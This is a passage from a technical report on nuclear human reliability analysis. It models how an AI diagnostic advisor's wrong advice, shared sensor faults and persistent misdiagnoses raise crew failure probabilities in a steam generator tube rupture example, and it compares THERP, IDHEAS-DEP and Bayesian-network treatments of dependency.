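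Any difference between the simulator and the plant could then mislead both the AI and the crew. If the simulated water level always rises promptly in the damaged generator, both may learn to rely on this. When the real level rises slowly, the AI may name the wrong generator or miss the rupture, and the crew may believe it because they also expected a prompt rise. Cho and Lee note that such differences can degrade AI diagnosis, but nobody seems to have measured how often they mislead the AI and the crew at the same time.

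The differences can be large when the simulator represents another design. The study of the small reactor simulated a leak of 3 square centimetres in both that reactor and a conventional one. The conventional reactor's make-up system raised its flow to offset the loss. The small reactor's system could not keep up, so pressure fell quickly and the reactor shut down after about 25 seconds. An AI trained on one of these plants would have learned the wrong signs of a leak for the other.

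An AI and the software that checks it can also share errors if both rely on the same simulator. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested language models that supervised a simulated chemical plant. Before a proposed change of settings took effect, a checker simulated the next six hours and vetoed the change if it led to trouble. The language model could query the same simulation while reasoning, and Alhazmi acknowledges that this exposes the checker to the same errors. The simulation started from the plant's exact state, so there were no such errors to share, but a real plant would have to estimate its state from noisy instruments. An analyst should not credit such a checker as an independent safeguard against wrong advice.

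Unfamiliar plant states can be difficult for both the AI and the crew, even if the simulator is accurate. Rare combinations of faults seldom appear in training data, and crews have little time to practise them. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) used 1,100 scenarios to test a neural network that predicts how an accident develops. The network's error tended to grow with a scenario's distance from the training data. No comparable measurement exists for crews facing the same scenarios.

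### When the AI is strong where the crew is weak

The covariance can be zero or negative. The idea behind it comes from research on backup equipment, which Littlewood (1996) reviewed and extended in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. He considers an emergency cooling system that works if either of two similar pumps starts. If each pump fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But if all pumps of that type fail in one environment out of ten and never elsewhere, both fail together 10% of the time, so the second pump adds nothing.

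If some environments are harsher than others, similar pumps always do worse than independence predicts. Littlewood showed that deliberately different components can do better than independence predicts, because one can be reliable in environments where the other is likely to fail.

Some of what makes an accident hard for a crew may not make it hard for an AI. A flood of alarms overwhelms operators, but software can read hundreds of alarms at once. The AI could also be wrong in easy cases for reasons unrelated to the plant. For example, a language model might invent an alarm, and a crew with working instruments would have a good chance of catching that error.

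In the tube rupture example, suppose the AI's average error rate stays at 0.0069. If all its errors occur in typical ruptures, wrong advice contributes about 0.0007 to the total HEP. If they all occur in atypical ruptures, it contributes about 0.0055, eight times as much.

The available evidence leans towards the AI and the crew finding the same plant states hard, because the cases that misled the AI in Berger and colleagues' datasets were evidently hard for people too. Those cases did not come from control rooms, so an analyst cannot use them to estimate the size of the covariance, but has no good reason to assume it is zero.

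### What a high t(x) can hide

t(x) for a class of cases can be high even if the machine's output has no effect on the person. The class may contain easier cases, in which both the machine and the person tend to succeed, and harder ones, in which both tend to fail. Strigini and colleagues therefore warn against reading t(x) as the harm that wrong advice does, and suggest calling it only a "coherence index".

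Suppose an analyst treats all ruptures with a failed monitor as one class, and crews ignore the AI. In half of these ruptures, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and crews fail 5% of the time. In the other half, the AI is wrong 40% of the time and crews fail 60% of the time. Overall, crews fail in 57% of the cases with wrong advice and 26% of those with correct advice, so t is 0.31.

The analyst would still get the right total HEP of 0.325 from these numbers, but would be wrong to use them to predict the effect of a change. Halving the AI's error rate throughout the class would appear to lower the HEP by about 0.03, but it would not change the HEP for crews who ignore the AI.

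In a simulator experiment, every crew faces the same scenario. If crews are randomly assigned correct or wrong advice, any reliable difference between the two groups is due to the advice. Records of real use need further analysis to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case, because the AI's wrong answers come disproportionately from harder cases.

### Splitting by plant state first

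The most direct remedy is to divide the accident by plant state before dividing it by advice. The event tree branches on whether the rupture is typical or atypical, and each of those branches then divides into correct, wrong and unavailable advice with its own probabilities. For s plant states, the total HEP is:

total HEP = Σ p(s) × [p(correct | s) × H(correct, s) + p(wrong | s) × H(wrong, s) + p(unavailable | s) × H(unavailable, s)]

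Calculating each plant state separately avoids the need for a separate covariance term, because the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each state before adding the results. But it requires 11 independent inputs for two plant states and 17 for three, compared with five for the ordinary split.

Estimating p(wrong) for each plant state takes much less work than estimating H(wrong). A developer can estimate p(wrong) by running the advisor on thousands of simulated ruptures without any operators. The test set has to contain enough atypical cases, since 30 tests without an error rule out only error rates above about 10%. Estimating H(wrong) requires crews, simulator time and a scenario for every state.

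The analyst also has to choose the states well. Strigini and colleagues would put two cases in the same class only if they are alike in everything that significantly affects their difficulty for the person and for the machine. For an AI advisor, that suggests sorting ruptures by which instruments work and which other faults are present. Sorting by the size of the release, as other parts of a PRA might, would mix easy and hard cases. If a class still contains both, the analysis misses some of the covariance within it.

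### Testing crews on the AI's own mistakes

An analyst who cannot estimate a separate H(wrong) for each plant state can estimate a single value from a representative sample of the AI's errors. The developer runs the advisor on a large set of simulated accidents and collects those in which its advice is wrong. Experimenters then draw scenarios from that collection, in proportion to how often each would occur, and give crews the advice the AI actually produced.

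In the tube rupture example, 72% of the scenarios in the collection would be atypical, and the crews would fail about 61% of the time. This is the correct failure rate for the split, because 0.0069 × 0.61 gives the true contribution of 0.0042. Thirty crews would be enough to distinguish 0.61 from 0.135, the average over all ruptures.

The result applies to only one version of the advisor. An update that fixed only the typical errors would lower p(wrong) but raise H(wrong) to 0.8, because the hardest mistakes would remain. An analyst who then updated only p(wrong) would make the advisor look safer than it was. The collection also cannot contain mistakes caused by differences between the simulator and the plant, because the scenarios came from the simulator.

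### Bounding the covariance

If nobody knows how the AI's errors are spread over the plant states, the analyst can assume the worst spread. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, developed this method for a reactor protection system with two channels, one containing software. There were fewer than 20 types of demand, and they could estimate how often the hardware failed for each, but they had only an average failure probability for the software.

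Their procedure, called bin-filling, assigns as many software failures as possible to the type of demand on which the other channel fails most often. Any left over go to the next worst type, and so on. No other distribution with the same average gives a higher probability that both channels fail.

The analyst assigns the advisor's wrong advice first to the plant state with the highest H(wrong), which here is atypical ruptures. These make up 5% of all ruptures, so they could account for the whole average error rate of 0.0069 if the AI were wrong in 13.8% of them. Wrong advice can therefore contribute at most 0.0069 × 0.8, or about 0.0055. If the average error rate were 0.08, atypical ruptures would account for 0.05 of it and typical ones for the remaining 0.03, so the bound would be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.043.

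Replacing H(wrong) with t(x) gives an upper bound on the total HEP. In the example, t is 0.776 for atypical ruptures, so the total can be at most 0.005 + 0.0069 × 0.776, or about 0.0104. This is slightly above the unaided crew's 0.010, so the advisor would not be approved on the basis of this bound, even though it helps a little.

Bishop and colleagues caution that their bound assumes the same failure probability for every demand of one type. If H(wrong) averages 0.8 across atypical ruptures but is close to 1 in some of them, and the AI makes its mistakes in those, the true contribution could exceed 0.0055. Using the highest plausible H(wrong) in each class makes the bound hold again. If that value is 1, the bound equals p(wrong), which is 0.0069.

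The analyst can ignore the covariance if H(wrong) is the same in every plant state, because the average then gives the right contribution from wrong advice however the AI's errors are distributed. An analyst could try to show that H(wrong) is the same across states for a plant where an independent display identifies the damaged generator equally clearly in all conditions.

### Linking both in a Bayesian network

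A Bayesian network can represent the shared causes directly. The analyst adds a variable for the condition of the sensors, draws arrows from it to the advice state and to the crew's failure, and keeps the arrow from the advice to the crew's failure. The network then raises both the probability of wrong advice and the HEP whenever a sensor fails. Without the sensor variable, the network gives the correct total only if the analyst has already averaged each HEP over the right cases.

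Lee and colleagues' 2008 network already included sensors. Connecting them to the diagnosis system would have been a small change to the diagram, but analysts would have needed the system's error rate for each combination of failed sensors. With 15 sensors that each work or fail, there are 32,768 combinations, so an analyst would have to group them.

In the example, 95% of failures after wrong advice occur in atypical ruptures, so an investigator reasoning backwards through the network from such a failure would look first for failed instruments. The same reasoning would show a designer where a second, independent measurement would help most.

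Simulator sessions that pause to ask operators what they think is happening could provide data on the crew. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) includes questionnaires for two pauses in a simulated tube rupture. The first asks which accident may have occurred and offers a tube rupture, a loss of coolant, a steam line break, a station blackout or "uncertain". If researchers also ran the AI on recordings of the same sessions, they could count how often the AI and the operators were both wrong. That would give j directly, provided the operators had not seen the AI's answer.

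### Keeping the AI quiet in unfamiliar states

The remedies above improve the estimate but don't change the plant. A designer can also reduce the covariance by having the advisor withhold its recommendation in the states where it is least reliable. If the advisor in the example gave no recommendation in atypical ruptures, and crews there did as well as crews that never had an advisor, the total HEP would fall from 0.0091 to 0.0064. Even if losing the advisor doubled the crews' HEP in those ruptures, the total would be 0.0088, still slightly below 0.0091.

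The advisor would need a way to detect such states. The accident-prediction study measured how far each scenario was from the training data and flagged distant ones for a full simulation instead of relying on the network's quick prediction. An advisor could use a similar measure to decide when to withhold advice, although it might miss a failed sensor whose readings look normal. Cho and Lee's interface instead shows operators whether each signal has passed a validity check, which could raise q when a sensor has failed.

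Each safeguard is of little use unless it works in the atypical states, so a developer should test it there. A screen that catches 90% of errors on average could still miss most of the errors that matter if they come from plausible but false readings.

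## What happens when several operator actions depend on the same AI?

An accident usually requires more than one action, and a crew may base several of them on the same diagnosis. In a tube rupture, the crew has to know which generator is damaged to decide which valves to close, which generators to use for cooling and which water level to watch afterwards. If the advisor names the wrong generator, the crew can get all three decisions wrong.

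### Two actions, one diagnosis

Suppose a crew that fails to isolate the damaged generator in time can still prevent a release by cooling the plant down with the healthy generators. Both actions have the same illustrative values as before: HEPs of 0.005 with correct advice (97% of ruptures), 0.5 with wrong advice (1%) and 0.01 with no advice (2%).

Each action has a total HEP of 0.01005. If the state of the advice at the second action had nothing to do with its state at the first, both actions would fail with a probability of 0.01005², or about 0.0001. If the state stays the same throughout, the calculation changes:

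P(both fail) = 0.97 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.02 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0025

This is 25 times higher, and wrong advice accounts for 99% of it. Only 1% of all crews receive wrong advice, but about half of the crews that fail the first action have received it. Those crews still have the same wrong diagnosis when they reach the second action, which raises the chance of a second failure after a first from 1% to 25%.

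A third action widens the gap. All three would fail about once in 800 ruptures if the state persists, compared with about once in a million if the state is fresh each time.

Persistence lowers the risk if the plant needs both actions to succeed. The probability that at least one fails drops from 0.0200 to 0.0176, because the two failures occur more often in the same accident. It raises the risk in sequences where the later action is supposed to make up for a failure of the earlier one.

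### One shared event before both actions

In an event tree, the analyst should therefore place the advice branch before both actions. In a fault tree, the same basic event, "the advice is wrong", should appear beneath both. PRA software counts a repeated event once, so it calculates 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025. If the analyst gives each action its own "wrong advice" event, the software multiplies by 0.01 twice and gets 0.000025, a hundredth of the right answer.

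Entering only the total HEPs causes a similar error, because the software multiplies 0.01005 by itself. Calculating the split in a separate worksheet is therefore safe for a single advised action but not for two in the same sequence. Many PRAs set a minimum for the joint probability of several human failures, but a minimum such as 0.00001 would not correct this error, because the wrong answer of 0.0001 is already above it.

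A recent EPRI method has a similar structure. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst groups actions that one misunderstanding could defeat, then adds a single event that fails all of them. In 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

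In their example, seven actions protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The analyst dismisses misleading information as a shared cause because the operators have many different alarms and readings, and gives the shared event a probability of 0.0005 for crews that concentrate on the wrong problem. An advisor that combines the readings into one recommendation weakens that reasoning, as it does in fire analysis. In the tube rupture example, wrong advice alone contributes 0.0025 to the joint failure, five times the value Thornsbury and colleagues recommend for accidents shorter than an hour.

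### The THERP levels

HRA analysts have long recognized that one human failure can make the next more likely. Boring (2015) notes in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* that most methods still borrow their treatment of this dependence from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out THERP's five levels of dependency in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft of their 1983 handbook. The analyst chooses a level based on how closely the two tasks are related in time, place, function and personnel. A formula then converts k, the second task's HEP on its own, into its HEP after the first task has failed.

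| Level | Formula | Second HEP if k = 0.01005 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.060 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0101 |

The persistent advisor, with a second HEP of 0.251, falls between moderate and high dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five THERP formulas have the form k + a × (1 − k), where a is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. For the advisor, a is about 24%.

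Little evidence supports these percentages. Swain and Guttmann chose them to give believable answers, after discarding a scale on which low dependency meant about 25%. Yang and Park estimated *a* for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a simulator and found values from 20% to 100%. Six of the eight estimates rest on a single student who failed both actions, so they hardly narrow the choice of percentages.

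The dependency level for an AI advisor depends on how often the advisor is wrong, so better data on operators would not be enough to determine it. With the three conditional HEPs unchanged, failure of the first action raises the HEP for the second to 5% if the advice is wrong once in 1,000 ruptures, and to 46% if it is wrong once in ten. The first figure corresponds to low dependency and the second is close to high, although the crew and its tasks are the same.

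THERP also attributes all the dependency to the immediately preceding task. After two failures in a row, the advice is almost certainly wrong, so the third HEP is about 0.5. An analyst who reused the advisor's second HEP of 0.251 for the third action would get a joint probability of 0.00063, half the true value.

The levels are more useful for a fair comparison with crews that have no advisor. Those crews can also carry one mistake into the next action, so the 0.0001 for independent failures is too favourable to them. The table applies the same level to crews without an advisor and, within each advice state, to crews with one.

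| Dependency between the crew's own failures | Both fail, no advisor | Both fail, persistent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Low | 0.0006 | 0.0029 |
| Moderate | 0.0015 | 0.0036 |
| High | 0.0051 | 0.0063 |

The advisor multiplies the risk of a double failure by 25 if unaided crews' failures are independent, but only by about 1.2 if those failures are already highly dependent. An analyst therefore needs to know how often unaided crews repeat a mistake before attributing the whole increase to the advisor.

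### A precedent from 1980

Swain and Guttmann don't use their own dependence levels for the case most like an AI advisor, in which a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to check three instruments. The setup is wrong 1% of the time, and all three checks then go wrong. The technician always accepts the first odd result, becomes suspicious at the second 90% of the time, and otherwise accepts the third too. The probability that all three instruments are miscalibrated is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001. If the three errors were independent, each with a probability of 0.01, it would be 0.000001.

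They refined the example by dividing the setup errors equally into small and large. A large error makes the technician suspicious 90% of the time at the first instrument and 99% of the time at the second. The probability of missing all three falls to about 0.0005, nearly all of it from small errors. Similarly, an AI advisor's most persistent mistakes should be the plausible ones.

### The steps of IDHEAS-DEP

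In the NRC's newer guidance, analysts look for the causes of dependency instead of choosing a level. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) wrote this guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, to accompany IDHEAS-ECA. An analyst first checks whether the two failures share a function or system, occur close together in time, or involve the same personnel, location or procedure. If none of these applies, the failures are independent. If both failures come from a flaw in the same procedure and nobody has a chance to correct it, the second HEP is 1.

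In all other cases, the analyst can go on to a screening step, which examines how the first failure could make the second action harder. Each effect that remains after this check receives a probability, d. For a crew that carries a misunderstanding forward, d is 0.05 if the crew is biased towards a wrong strategy or finds part of the situation unfamiliar, 0.1 if both are true, and 0.3 if its picture of the situation is wrong. The effects combine with the second action's own HEP:

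second HEP = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

With k at 0.01005 and a single d of 0.3, the second HEP is 0.307 and the probability that both actions fail is 0.0031, about a fifth above the advisor's 0.0025. But the same misunderstanding also appears under shared functions (0.3) and shared procedures (0.35). An analyst who counted it all three times would get a second HEP of 0.68. A third, more detailed step replaces these values with a new IDHEAS-ECA calculation for the second action.

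The NRC appears not to have published a final version of the guidance by late 2026. In *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), it invited public comments on the guidance until 26 January 2026. The cover sheet of one response, Joshi's *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-20929* (2026), lists the guidance as NUREG-2258, which suggests that the NRC plans to publish it in its main series of technical reports. Joshi proposed that AI could help analysts assess dependency, which is different from advising a crew.

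IDHEAS-DEP cannot represent an advisor directly because Kichline and colleagues instruct analysts to count only the changes that the first failure causes, not conditions that would have existed without it. Wrong advice exists before the crew acts, so it is not a dependency under this rule. The analyst has to split both actions by advice state first, and can then use IDHEAS-DEP within each state for any dependency the first failure adds.

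The flawed procedure is an exception to that logic and the closest match to a flawed advisor. But treating the two actions as completely dependent would give a joint probability of 0.01005, four times too high, because it would also assume a second failure for crews that had correct advice and were merely slow the first time.

In IDHEAS-DEP, a relevant success between two failures breaks the dependency. This rule can fail when the advice stays the same. A crew that fails one action and succeeds at the next then still has a one-in-three chance of having a wrong diagnosis, and its HEP for a third action is 0.17 instead of 0.01. The rule holds if the crew succeeded because it had stopped believing the advisor.

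### Could the AI count as another crew member?

THERP covers dependency between two people, so an analyst could treat the advisor as a colleague who speaks first. This works well for a single action. If the unaided crew's HEP is 0.01 and its dependency on the advisor is high, THERP gives an HEP of 0.505 when the advisor is wrong, and its matching formula for successes gives 0.005 when the advisor is right. These values nearly match the illustrative H(wrong) and H(correct). THERP has had levels between zero and complete dependency since 1980, which counts against Nuclear AI Wiki's argument that existing dependency models handle the link between operators and AI poorly because it is neither absent nor complete.

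Under THERP's rule about the preceding task, the analyst assesses the second action's dependence on the crew's first action rather than on the AI advisor. Assigning high dependency between the two actions would give a joint failure probability of about 0.005, twice the right value, because the calculation would treat crews that failed despite correct advice as if they had been misled.

The wiki objects that SPAR-H, which adapted THERP's dependence levels, cannot combine a prior action, an AI recommendation and the operator's response. The objection is sound for a sequence of actions, but an analyst can address it without replacing the method. The analyst needs a separate HEP for the second action for each combination of advice state and first-action outcome, six in all, and the probability that the advice changes between the two actions.

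The outcome of the first action matters because it can show whether the crew understands the situation. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependency to a mistaken understanding that lasts from one action to the next. A second failure is more likely if the operators misunderstood the situation and nothing has corrected them, but not if the first failure was a slip by operators who understood it. The analyst therefore needs to know why the first action failed, which an ordinary PRA seldom records. Adding a branch for the quality of the AI's advice supplies part of the reason.

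A crew that has already believed a wrong diagnosis will probably believe it again. If its HEP for the second action is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the joint probability rises to 0.0045. If exactly the same crews are misled both times, the joint probability is 0.0050, which is 50 times the figure for independent failures.

*Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (Hamza, 2024) offers one way to build such links into the PRA. Hamza divides each human failure into diagnosis, decision and action, and uses Bayesian networks to connect the parts that share a cause. Wrong AI advice would then connect the two diagnoses, but a slip in closing a valve would remain independent. Hamza also applies the approach to several reactors with a shared control room, where one AI advisor could mislead operators about more than one reactor.

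### When the crew discovers the mistake

Wrong advice need not last. Let s be the probability that the advice state carries over from the first action to the second, and suppose that otherwise the second action gets an unrelated new state. The joint probability is then a weighted average of the two extremes:

P(both fail) = s × 0.00253 + (1 − s) × 0.00010

| Probability that the state persists | Both actions fail | Compared with no persistence |
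|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00034 | 3.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00131 | 13 times |
| 0.9 | 0.00228 | 23 times |
| 1 | 0.00253 | 25 times |

Even a 4% chance of persistence doubles the joint probability, so an analyst needs strong evidence to leave it out. The value of s should also describe crews that have already failed once on wrong advice. Crews that notice mistakes easily are rarer in that group, so an s measured across all crews would be too low.

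According to Whaley and Kelly, any source of information can correct the crew, provided the crew does not explain it away. The first failure may supply that information. If the crew isolates a healthy generator, water keeps rising in the damaged one, and the crew's diagnosis becomes harder to defend with each minute. But an advisor that offers a plausible reason for the rising level could help the crew dismiss the best evidence of its mistake.

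Kichline and colleagues accept that new cues can break a crew's shared misunderstanding only if additional people are available to detect them and there is enough time. They also accept a shift technical advisor who has reason to review the crew's actions. Thornsbury and colleagues multiply the failure probability by 0.1 for help from the emergency response team or extra crew, but only if more than an hour is available. In a longer accident, that factor would cut the joint probability from 0.0025 to about 0.0003. A tube rupture with a 30-minute limit would get no credit.

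The advisor may also correct itself as new data arrive. To measure how often it does, a developer can run it, without operators, through simulated accidents in which the first action fails, and count how many wrong diagnoses remain at the second action. The simulation has to include the effects of the wrong action because those effects should change the diagnosis. A language model that receives its own earlier answer along with the new data may behave differently from one that starts fresh, so the test should match how the plant would use the model.

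### Checks that use the same AI

A second operator or an outside team can expose wrong advice only if they do not rely on it too. Suppose a reviewer with independent information misses 10% of wrong diagnoses, and let g be the probability that the reviewer simply shares the advisor's error. The chance of missing the mistake is then:

P(check misses wrong advice) = g + (1 − g) × 0.1

The check misses 10% of wrong diagnoses if the reviewer never shares the AI's error (g = 0). If the reviewer reads the same AI's summary and shares its error half the time (g = 0.5), the check misses 55%. The probability that the diagnosis is wrong and the check misses it is then 0.0014, five times as high as with an independent reviewer. The calculation uses THERP's formula for high dependency with a different starting value.

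Asking the same model again deserves almost no credit if it returns the same answer to the same data, because g is then close to 1. A different model is a better check, though it may have been trained on the same simulator or rely on the same failed sensors. The analyst can justify more credit for an operator who directly compares the water levels in all the generators before reading the advisor's recommendation.
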